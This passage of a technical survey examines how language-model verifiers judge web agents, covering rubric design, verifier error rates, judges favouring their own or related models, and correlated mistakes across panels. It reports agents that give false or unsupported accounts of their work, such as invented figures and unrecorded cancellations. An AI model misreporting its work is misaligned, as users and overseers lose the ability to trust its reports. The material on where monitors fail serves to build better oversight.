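WebJudge writes its key points before it looks at any screenshots, much as in self-grounded verification. It still wrongly passed 22% and 40% of the failures in the two human-labelled sets that Rosset and colleagues collected, so stating the requirements first is not enough by itself. One possible weakness is that WebJudge rates each screenshot for the task as a whole, so a screenshot that matters only for one small requirement may get a low rating and be dropped before the final step.

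Xue and colleagues left out the agent's final answer because of the false claims mentioned earlier and because some agents don't give one. But for many tasks, the answer is what the user wanted. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, one agent had to list certain neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. It reached the right page and extracted the maps' names but never gave the user the list. A verifier that doesn't see the final answer can easily miss this failure. A human annotator also missed it on the first pass because the earlier work looked correct.

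### The Universal Verifier, from rubric to verdict

The Universal Verifier uses the agent's final answer but checks it against the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues illustrate parts of the process with a task in which an agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

The model writes the rubric after reading only the task. In this example, the criteria are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as possible without placing the order, since the agent had no explicit permission to do that. In early versions, the model wrote and scored the rubric in a single request, and it wrote lenient criteria that matched what the agent had done. Andrade and colleagues found the same fault when a model described the task with the attempt already in view. In both cases, the remedy is to have the model write before it sees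 the attempt.

**Scoring without screenshots.** The model scores the attempt twice, first from the list of actions alone and later with the screenshots. A scorer that can see the screenshots may use them to fill in support for the agent's unfounded claims, so a difference between the two scores points to possible fabrication.

**Rating the screenshots.** The model rates every screenshot against every criterion. In the face wash case, one screenshot got 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria. The last screenshot got 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for progress with the purchase. The verifier then keeps the few highest-rated screenshots for each criterion, so that evidence for less prominent criteria isn't lost. If two screenshots have the same rating, it ranks the later one higher because that one is more likely to show the current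 state.

The model extracts the evidence from the selected screenshots and scores the criteria again. If the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the model goes by the screenshots. The face wash agent lost a point because it misspelled the brand name Cardon as "Caron". In another attempt, an agent summarising a research paper reported a 6.2% improvement on one measure, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

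The verifier also needs a rule for things that the screenshots don't show. An agent asked for the highest-ranked team in the NHL's Western Conference looked at only one of the conference's two divisions. It fails because it didn't see all the information it needed. The agent that never opened the second page of phone cases would fail for the same reason. But if an agent has looked through a business's pages and found no way to book online, it is allowed to report that there is none.

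The model next does the separate pass for side effects described earlier, and only then decides whether the user got what they wanted. That decision doesn't follow automatically from the rubric score.

All this takes many requests. For a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the Universal Verifier made 65, although many of them can run at the same time. Based on its description, WebJudge would need about 49 for the same attempt, while self-grounded verification would need two and the WebVoyager evaluator one. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to rate the screenshots for WebJudge, which left two requests per attempt for the large model.

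### When the rubric is wrong

A bad rubric can fail a good attempt even if the model scores every criterion correctly. In one task, an agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. Rosset and colleagues compare how an older rubric and the Universal Verifier's rubric scored the same attempt:

| Criterion | Older rubric | New rubric |
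|---|---|---|
| Name, time and place of the event | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ticket price | 0 of 1 | – |
| Link to the event | 0 of 1 | – |
| Names of the performers | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Search for a performer on Spotify | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Selection of songs | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Links to Spotify | 0 of 1 | – |
| Total | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The agent earned five points under both rubrics, but under the older one it lost three more for leaving out ticket prices and links, which the user had never asked for. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 80% or more as a success, so the invented criteria turned a success into a failure. For a task about a hotel in Jakarta and a nearby coffee shop, switching to the newer rubric raised the score from 2 of 8 to 9 of 9.

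The opposite mistake is to write a criterion that tests for something close to, but different from, what the user asked. If the user wants to know how many people work remotely, a criterion about the number of remote job postings will pass a wrong answer.

Criteria can also depend on one another, so that one mistake loses points several times. For example, an agent had to find the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and reported Timberlake's net worth. The new rubric takes off points for the wrong choice but not for the net worth, which the agent reported correctly for the person it had chosen. The outcome is still a failure, because the user received the wrong man's net worth.

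By an informal estimate, better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during the Universal Verifier's development. The researchers attribute the rest to the other steps combined, and their results don't show how much each contributed.

### How often the Universal Verifier is wrong

On the 140 WebTailBench attempts, the error rates of the three verifiers with their usual models were as follows:

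| Verifier | Outcome FPR | Outcome FNR | Process FPR | Process FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator (GPT-4o) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The WebVoyager evaluator wrongly passed about 27 of the 59 failed attempts, WebJudge passed about 13, and the Universal Verifier passed at most one. The Universal Verifier and WebJudge each rejected roughly 26 successful attempts. The process columns are a less fair test of the two older verifiers, which give a single verdict and were not designed to judge how well the agent acted.

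On the 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts, the Universal Verifier again passed the fewest failures, but it rejected 31% of the successes, while the other two rejected only 12%. Its process FPR was 0.20, higher than in the first set. As earlier sections explained, its low FPR is partly due to its newer model, and its outcome FNR on this second set is about twice as high against the blind labels.

### The opposite fault

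A verifier designed to catch every fault will also flag some that no user would care about, such as an agent's failure to distinguish an apartment from a rental unit. The earlier rule separating minor flaws from critical ones reduced this problem, but in both sets the finished Universal Verifier still rejected almost a third of the attempts that people considered successful.

A newer model can make this worse, as it did for WebJudge on GPT-5.2. Andrade and colleagues measured agreement bias only in models up to GPT-5. A verifier that already rejects many successes probably doesn't need an extra step to look for omissions, so a team should measure how often its verifier passes failures and how often it rejects successes before choosing a remedy.

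Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could tune the verifier. They told the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to raise kappa without raising the FPR. Starting with empty instructions, it reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day, while the human expert reached about 0.7 after three weeks. It made small corrections for individual cases and missed general principles such as the one about minor flaws.

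When it started from the expert's version instead, it improved on the expert's best result, mostly by making the verifier less strict about minor flaws. Under one new instruction, the verifier judges whether a reasonable user would call the result useful, which corrected more than ten false rejections over details like approximate walking times. The most effective change passes the rubric score to the final step. If the agent earned at least 95% of the points, the verifier has to name a specific critical problem to fail the attempt.

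The system kept only four of the ten changes in that second experiment. It withdrew four because they let more failures through and two because kappa fell. These decisions often depended on very few attempts. Two of the changes were withdrawn because the verifier passed two of the 34 process failures with them and only one without them. The system also withdrew one change and later accepted it in the same form, after a repeat run of the unchanged verifier showed that the earlier kappa had been high by chance.

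## Does a model favour its own work or that of related models?

Language models acting as judges often score their own output higher than other judges do, and some also favour models from the same developer. In two autumn 2026 studies of customer-service agents, this bias had little effect on the overall ranking, but it could decide a comparison between agents of similar quality. Most of the evidence comes from text, and it is much less clear how much the bias affects verdicts on agents that operate a screen.

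### A high score can be deserved

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the output of other models from the same developer. Both are hard to measure because a model that is good at a task produces good work, and a fair verifier running on that model should give the work a high score.

In a 2024 study by He and colleagues, each of three models, acting as evaluator, gave the highest success rate to the agent that ran on that same model. At most one of those agents can have been the best, so at least two of the evaluators were wrong. But researchers can't tell from the scores alone which ones were wrong, or how much of each high score was due to bias. They need an independent measure of quality.

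### Subtracting a gold score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a "gold" judgement as that measure. A model compares its own answers with another model's answers to the same questions. Let w be the share of questions on which it prefers its own answer, and w* the share on which the gold judges prefer that answer. Then

DBG = w − w*

where DBG stands for the difference between the possibly biased judge and the gold judge. A positive score suggests self-preference.

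In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. It preferred them to those of Llama-3.1-70B on 52.3% of questions, while the gold judges preferred them on 54.5%, giving Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers on 50.0% of questions, so comparing the two models' judgements alone would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

The gold judgement came from three other language models. On a sample of 100 questions, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. It gave one model a win rate of 66%, while the annotators gave that model 63%. This 3-point gap is larger than some DBG scores, such as Qwen2.5-14B's 2.1 points, so small scores are weak evidence that a model favours its own work.

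A high DBG score can also result from poor judgement rather than bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had a DBG score of 41.7 points when its answers competed with those of Llama-3.1-70B. A judge that picked at random would choose its own answers half the time, so if the gold judges preferred those answers only 8% of the time, it would score 42 points without any favouritism. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but larger models are also better at telling good answers from bad ones, which would also lower their scores.

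### Controlling for quality with a regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores and a regression that also allows for differences in strictness:

judge's score = α + δ + β·S + γ·own + λ·family + η + ε

Here S is the human score for the same answer, δ is the judge's general strictness, and β describes how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. The variable "own" is 1 when the judge scores its own answer and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference. The variable "family" is 1 when the judge scores a different model from its own family, so λ measures family preference. α is a constant, η adjusts for the quality being scored, such as completeness or helpfulness, and ε is random error.

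Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and the constant, strictness and other adjustments are zero. Two answers each have a human score of 0.5. The judge gives another developer's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

In one study, nine models answered 596 prompts, and three people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, about 0.02 on scores that mostly lay between 0.90 and 1, but large enough to affect a comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All nine models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of which current models are biased.

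Other effects can also look like self-preference in the regression. If a judge favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, that preference will appear in γ. When noisy human scores capture only part of the real difference in quality, the regression corrects for only part of it, and a judge whose answers really are better will seem to favour itself.

### Comparing two verifiers

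When there are no human scores, researchers can compare two verifiers on the same work. Suppose a Claude verifier and a GPT verifier score the same attempts from 1 to 7:

| | Claude agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude verifier | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT verifier | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The Claude verifier scores Claude agents 1.2 points higher than the other verifier does, and other agents 0.5 points higher. The *difference of differences* is therefore 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 points. Because both verifiers scored the same attempts, the quality of the work cancels out, as does any constant difference in strictness.

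The result does not show which verifier is biased. The Claude verifier may be scoring Claude agents too high, or the GPT verifier may be scoring them too low.

It is also possible that neither verifier is biased. If the Claude agents are better, the Claude verifier may score that difference as 1.5 points and the GPT verifier as 0.8 because the two spread their scores differently, which would produce the same 0.7-point gap. Separating these explanations requires a measure of how good the agents really are.

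### Claude agents under a Claude verifier

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) applied this comparison to agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings. The agents talked to a simulated customer and used software tools to look up and change records. There were 25 agents, built from fourteen models by six developers, with most of the models run at two randomness settings. They produced about 3,700 conversations. Database checks, supplemented by a language model in the shop tasks, determined which attempts had succeeded.

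GPT-5.5 was about 0.8 points stricter than Claude Opus 4.8 on a 7-point scale. The difference between the two verifiers was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. For an older pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, it was 0.67 points larger. The paper calls this self-preference, but Opus 4.8 was not one of the agents, so the 0.75 points could only be a preference for related models.

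Because the outcomes are known, it is possible to check which verifier was further from them. The published ranks, in which 1 is the best of the 25 agents, give these averages:

| | By verified success | By Claude Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Claude agents | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Three OpenAI agents | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both verifiers ranked the Claude agents too low, GPT-5.5 by a wider margin. The two agents on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 84% and 87% of their tasks, but GPT-5.5 ranked them and every other Claude agent below both Qwen3-235B agents, which succeeded on 57% and 59%. Both verifiers ranked the three OpenAI agents highest. So the 0.75 points may come less from Opus 4.8 favouring related models than from GPT-5.5 underrating them.

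These averages are a rough guide. The verifiers also scored service quality and compliance with company policy, so their scores may differ from the success rates for good reason. The best agents had similar success rates, so their exact ranks are unreliable. The Claude agents succeeded on about 78% of their tasks on average, compared with about 51% for all the others, so the two verifiers may just spread their scores differently at the top of the scale.

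Across all 25 agents, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the ranking by verified success was 0.94 for Opus 4.8 and 0.84 for GPT-5.5, where 1 means the same order. The correlations are high partly because the agents ranged from very weak to very strong. When two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, Opus 4.8 ranked the less successful one higher in 31% of cases and GPT-5.5 did so in 39%.

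In the published scores, the 11 most successful agents were all within 0.94 points of one another, so a preference that shifted one family's scores by 0.75 points could reorder most of them. It could also lift an agent over a fixed pass mark. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore recommend checking pass marks against another developer's verifier when the agent and the original verifier come from the same developer.

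### Four verifiers on customer complaints

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared four verifiers. Seven models acted as agents handling complaints from simulated customers, such as lost baggage or a wrong charge. The verifiers scored how each agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the remedy was fair.

The researchers first expressed each score in standard deviations from that verifier's average, which corrects for differences in both strictness and spread. If z is the resulting score, a verifier's advantage for a given dialogue is

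d = z from this verifier − average z from the other three

| Verifier | Advantage for its own agent | Largest advantage for any other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.07 (Qwen3-32B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.05 (GPT-4o mini) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.13 (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5 | 0.09 | 0.07 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

Every verifier gave its largest advantage to its own agent. On the original 5-point scale, this advantage was roughly 0.3 points for Llama and less than 0.1 for GPT-5. For DeepSeek and GPT-5, it was barely larger than the advantage each gave to one competitor.

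GPT-5 showed no sign of favouring models from its own family. It scored GPT-4o only 0.03 higher than the other verifiers did, which could be chance, and it scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 lower than they did.

The bias had almost no effect on the ranking. All four verifiers, including the DeepSeek one, put GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second. Their rankings differed only in whether Llama or Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth.

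This study has no known outcomes, so each verifier's score is relative to the other three. For any one agent, the four advantages must add up to zero. Llama's 0.27 could mean that Llama overrated its own agent, that the others underrated it, or both. Ng and colleagues collected human ratings for 200 dialogues, but used them to choose their main verifier, not to measure self-preference.

### Does a related model miss more mistakes?

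Even without any favouritism, a verifier can be a poor check on a related model because both make the same mistakes.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions, from mathematics and Sudoku to general knowledge. In *self-verification*, a model checks its own answers. In *same-family verification*, it checks answers from other sizes of the same model, and in *cross-family verification*, answers from a different family.

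They measured how useful a verifier was by its *verifier gain*:

gain = precision of the verifier − accuracy of the model that answers

The gain is how much accuracy should improve if the model keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. When it checks its own work, it accepts 95% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Precision is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.28) = 67%, for a gain of 7 points. A verifier from another family accepts 85% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Its precision is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.12) = 81%, for a gain of 21 points.

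In the tests, cross-family verification gave the largest gains and self-verification the smallest. The better a model was at answering questions, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and its family. When judging answers from other families, better models accepted wrong ones slightly less often.

Lu and colleagues also compared the models' written solutions. The more a wrong solution resembled the verifier's own, the more likely the verifier was to accept it. This held within and across model families, so a verifier from another developer does not necessarily reason differently.

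Training for reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 percentage points on average and made them better at checking other families' answers. But when they checked their own answers, they accepted more mistakes and gained less. One likely reason is that these models already correct the mistakes they can find while answering, so they gain little from checking again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

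Favouritism is therefore only one possible explanation. Strong models also have less room to improve, since a model with 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 points. The cross-family average for a strong verifier includes answers from much weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to catch, so some of the apparent benefit of choosing another family may come from this difference in the answers. The study also counts a model before and after this training as two different families, which makes its family comparisons harder to interpret.

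### Judging an action from an earlier turn

Where an action appears in a conversation can also change a model's judgement of it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. The models then rated how likely each fix was to be correct, from 0 to 10.

The researchers had the model rate the same fix in different settings. In one, the fix was part of the user's message in a fresh conversation. In others, it was in the model's own previous turn, or the model wrote and rated it in a single response. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a random working fix gets a higher rating than a random broken one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

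| Where the model rated its own fix | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| After its own earlier turn | 0.92 |
| In the same response | 0.89 |

The scores were lower mainly because the model rated broken fixes higher, while its ratings for working ones changed less. The fix was the same, so a preference for its style or content can't explain the change. Simply telling the model that it had written the fix had very little effect, and letting it reason more did not reliably help.

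The effect was strongest when the model had itself produced the action in that conversation, and much weaker when researchers had placed another model's work in the earlier turn. A team that tests a verifier on stored examples could therefore judge it reliable, then get worse results when an agent uses it to check work the agent has just done.

The remedy is to judge the work in a separate request, as most of the verifiers described in earlier sections already do. A separate request matters more for an agent that reviews its own work before reporting that a task is complete. However, it removes only the effect of the earlier turn, and the same model may still prefer the kind of work it produces.

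### Hiding the author's name

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested for that preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

For each answer, the researchers calculated

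rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is one place. Both rankings are of the same answer, so a model isn't counted as biased just because it writes good answers.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. For each answer, one of the seven other judges came from the same developer as the model that wrote it. If that judge also favoured the answer, the true self-preference was slightly larger than 1.22 places.

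When the researchers revealed the name of each answer's author on a subset of 200 questions, the bias fell by an average of 0.094 places, so hiding the names had not reduced it. The bias also persisted when judges ranked the answers without a list of criteria. In consultations with a simulated patient, it was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

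The models must have been responding to something in the answers themselves, perhaps the style, the choice of facts or the clinical advice. Chen and colleagues found that style accounted for part of the bias in their study. When they had another model rewrite both competing answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4.

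A developer can't rewrite a sequence of clicks in this way, but can remove the agent's stated reasoning and put its actions in a standard format, as Andrade and colleagues did. The final answer is harder to change because its exact wording may determine whether the task succeeded.

Models can still favour their own text when the input includes images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the average score of each model's captions, they found that all 12 models favoured their own. LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, also favoured captions from related models. But the models wrote these captions themselves, whereas a screenshot of a shopping cart comes mostly from the website and contains less of the agent's style for a verifier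 to prefer.

### What is known about agents that operate a screen?

None of the self-preference studies in this section used computer-use trajectories with known outcomes. Such a test could apply the difference of differences to false positive rates. Let verifier A share a model with agent a, and let verifier B and agent b run on other models. Both verifiers judge the same failed attempts:

D = [FPR of A on a − FPR of B on a] − [FPR of A on b − FPR of B on b]

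A positive D means that verifier A is especially lenient towards failures by its own model. Using only failed attempts ensures that a better agent doesn't get a higher score just for succeeding more often. A verifier could also favour its own agent by rejecting fewer of its successes, so the researchers would need to compare false negative rates in the same way.

The detection rates from Andrade and colleagues in the previous section allow a rough version of this calculation. Verifier A is Gemini 2.5 Flash, verifier B is Gemini 2.0 Flash, agent a runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and agent b runs on GPT-4o. Then D = (53 − 72) − (37 − 58) = 2 points, which is close to zero and could be chance. Both verifiers are Google models, so any preference they shared for agents running on Google models would cancel out, and the result applies only to self-preference.

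Two earlier results also give little sign of a strong bias. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench overrated the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL more than the one built on GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues found no sign that their Claude judge favoured Claude agents. Each of these tests involved only a few models, and none included the newest ones.

If the false positive rates are around 20%, a test needs about 500 failed attempts by each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a D of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. It needs fewer if the two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

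### Choosing another family or correcting the scores

The question-answering results support using a verifier from another developer as a precaution, but doing so can also make an evaluation less accurate. In *GAUGE*, a team might have replaced Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 to avoid family preference towards Claude agents. GPT-5.5 agreed less well with verified success, ranked the Claude agents even further below their true place and chose the wrong agent more often in close comparisons. Both verifiers ranked the OpenAI agents too high, so changing developer wouldn't have corrected that error.

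With human labels or known outcomes, a team can measure the bias and correct for it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the estimated self-preference and family preference from the judge's scores. If the estimated self-preference, γ, is 0.25 and a judge gives its own answer 0.65, the corrected score is 0.40, the same as for an equally good answer from another model. The estimate applies only to similar tasks and outputs, so the team has to measure the bias again when either changes.

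A pass-or-fail verifier has no score to subtract from, so the equivalent is to measure its false positive and false negative rates separately for each agent, as Fiedler recommends for any comparison between models. If an Opus 4.8 verifier passes 20% of a Claude agent's failures and 10% of a GPT agent's, the comparison needs correcting whether the cause is family preference, more convincing mistakes or a shared blind spot. The labelled sample should therefore include enough failed attempts by every agent in the comparison.

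## Does asking again, or asking several models, help?

Asking the same model again makes a verdict more repeatable but rarely more accurate. Asking models from several developers helps only as far as they make different mistakes, and strong models often make the same ones. In several published tests, a vote among many models did no better than the best single model.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

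Suppose three verifiers each pass 20% of failed attempts. If their mistakes are independent, the majority passes a failure when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three verifiers each pass 20% of failures and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the false positive rate to 10.4%. But if all three always pass the same failures, the rate stays at 20%, and adding more verifiers that pass those same failures doesn't lower it.

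Majority voting raises the error rate when each verifier is wrong more often than right. The WebVoyager evaluator passed 60% of the failures in one of the human-labelled sets described earlier. Three independent verifiers with that error rate would pass 65% by majority vote.

Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from one model can reduce false positives only if the model's mistakes vary between verdicts. If a model has a false positive rate of 20% because every failure has a one in five chance of passing each time, a majority of three lowers the rate to 10.4%. If the model always passes the same fifth of the failures, the rate stays at 20%. When mistakes are only partly random, voting favours the verdict that the model usually gives on each attempt, so a failure that it passes 90% of the time passes a majority of three 97% of the time. Leniency is mostly consistent across repeated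 verdicts, which fits the finding by Andrade and colleagues that voting hardly reduced agreement bias.

### Asking the same model again

A strong model's verdicts can be very repeatable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 774 runs in which an agent had not covered all of its files. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each run eight times from identical input, deciding whether the agent admitted this, left it out or claimed to have finished. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of the runs. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so using the majority instead of one verdict would have changed only about 2% of the results. The model could still have made the same mistake all eight times.

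*trajectory-judge* (2026) reports that taking a majority vote over three verdicts from one judge tripled the time per trajectory, from about 10 to 30 seconds, with no measurable gain. In some of its test cases, the agent's final reply contained a claim that nothing in the record supported, such as having cancelled a subscription that the record never mentioned. The vote missed 42 of these claims, and for 32 of them, none of the three verdicts flagged a problem.

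In the other 10, a single verdict had flagged the attempt and the vote overruled it. Flagging an attempt whenever any verdict did would have caught 36% of unsupported claims, up from about 16% with the majority vote (inferred from the published figures). But if 5% of attempts had faults, the share of flags that were correct would have dropped from 82% to 70%. The researchers also chose this rule after seeing the votes, so it may do worse on new data.

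### Browser Use's 104 runs and 11 verifiers

In 2026, Browser Use, which sells software for web agents, published its own account of a larger experiment. *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, by co-founder Gregor Zunic, separates variation in the agent from variation in the verifier. An agent running on GPT-5.5 attempted the same 106 tasks five times. It solved about 89 each time, but it solved 40 of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

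The company then took 104 finished runs and changed only the model that judged them. Eleven verifiers gave success rates from 62.5% to 83.7% (65 to 87 runs). They all agreed that 48 runs passed and 9 failed, but disagreed on the other 47. The company had human labels for these runs, but the account doesn't compare each verifier with them, so we can't tell from the spread alone which verifier was most accurate.

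Some disagreements between verifiers came from the task itself. In one case, the agent had to open a recommended "space" on a website and report how many followers a top contributor had. The page of recommendations required a login, so the agent used a public space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five verifiers passed the attempt and six failed it.

Browser Use stopped asking its verifier for a pass or fail verdict. The verifier now estimates, from 0 to 100, how much of the requested outcome the agent delivered correctly and with evidence. The company ran one verifier four times on the same attempts, changing only a setting that should not have mattered. When it converted the scores to pass or fail, the success rate varied by 20 percentage points, while the average score varied by half a point.

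Zunic attributes the 20-point gap to coin flips on borderline tasks, but independent coin flips probably wouldn't produce a gap that large. Even if all 104 verdicts were coin flips, the highest and lowest of four success rates would typically be about 10 points apart. It seems more likely that many scores lay close to the pass mark and crossed it together. The 0–100 score avoids that problem, but it doesn't show how many tasks the agent completed. An average of 80 could mean that the agent completed 80% of the tasks, or that it left every task one-fifth unfinished.

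The company also runs the verifier three times and takes the median, which is the middle score. The table shows three of its examples:

| Three scores for the same attempt | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 84, 88, 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 96, 98, 10 | 68 | 96 |
| 20, 25, 95 | 47 | 25 |

In the first row, the median smooths out small differences. In the second, it ignores the 10, which is right if that score was a mistake. But verifiers can easily miss an agent's single error in a long record. In another of the company's examples, an agent looking for listings under $2,000 set the filter to $20,000 at step 34 of 160, and every later step looked fine. If only one of three verifiers finds such an error and gives a 10, the median discards the only correct score. In the third row, the median discarded the 95, which was correct.

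Browser Use tried sending such disagreements to a fourth model. That model's decisions changed from run to run, and the final result became less stable. The company went back to the median, which Zunic says makes the verifier "consistent, not correct", and accepted that it would miss a few real faults.

Even with better models, an arbiter also can't correct mistakes that never reach it. *Transect* (2026), on software for evaluating long agent runs, describes a review step that starts when the judges' agreement or stated confidence falls below 0.6. If every judge confidently makes the same mistake, the review never starts.

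### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

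They then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The resulting error in a model's score is

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right)

Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60% correctly. They give the same wrong answer on 9% of the questions, and the weaker model is right on 5% where the judge is wrong. The judge therefore scores the weaker model at 60 + 9 − 5 = 64%. A stronger model answers 90% correctly, gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 5%, and is right on 12% where the judge is wrong, so the judge scores it at 90 + 5 − 12 = 83%. The measured gap between the two models is 19 points, while the real gap is 30.

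Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models related to them, and underrated more accurate ones. A verifier checking an agent's work on a computer has screenshots, so it doesn't depend only on its own answer. But if it mistakes a translucent phone case for an opaque one, it passes an agent that made the same mistake and fails one that didn't.

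Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are with a score called CAPA:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models choose the same answer, computed from the probabilities they assign to each option, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their accuracies were unchanged but their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65.3%, of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ_p is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

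All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

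Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. They compared only models from different developers in this analysis, so having the same developer can't explain the trend. They did not establish the cause. Their data, like those of Kim and colleagues, come from exam-style questions and models that are now old.

### How many independent votes does a panel have?

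The effect of shared mistakes on a panel can be put as a number. If k judges have the same error rate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel's average error rate is as uncertain as that of

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0, this equals k. With ρ = 1, it is 1, however many judges there are.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. The models' mistakes had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about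 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

Rewording the prompt and sampling more randomly barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason first made their errors more alike. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Comparing the panel with its best member slightly favours the single model, because a team needs labelled data to know which member is best.

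Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included much newer models. Their judges chose the better of two chat answers in 400 pairs with known preferences:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
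| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
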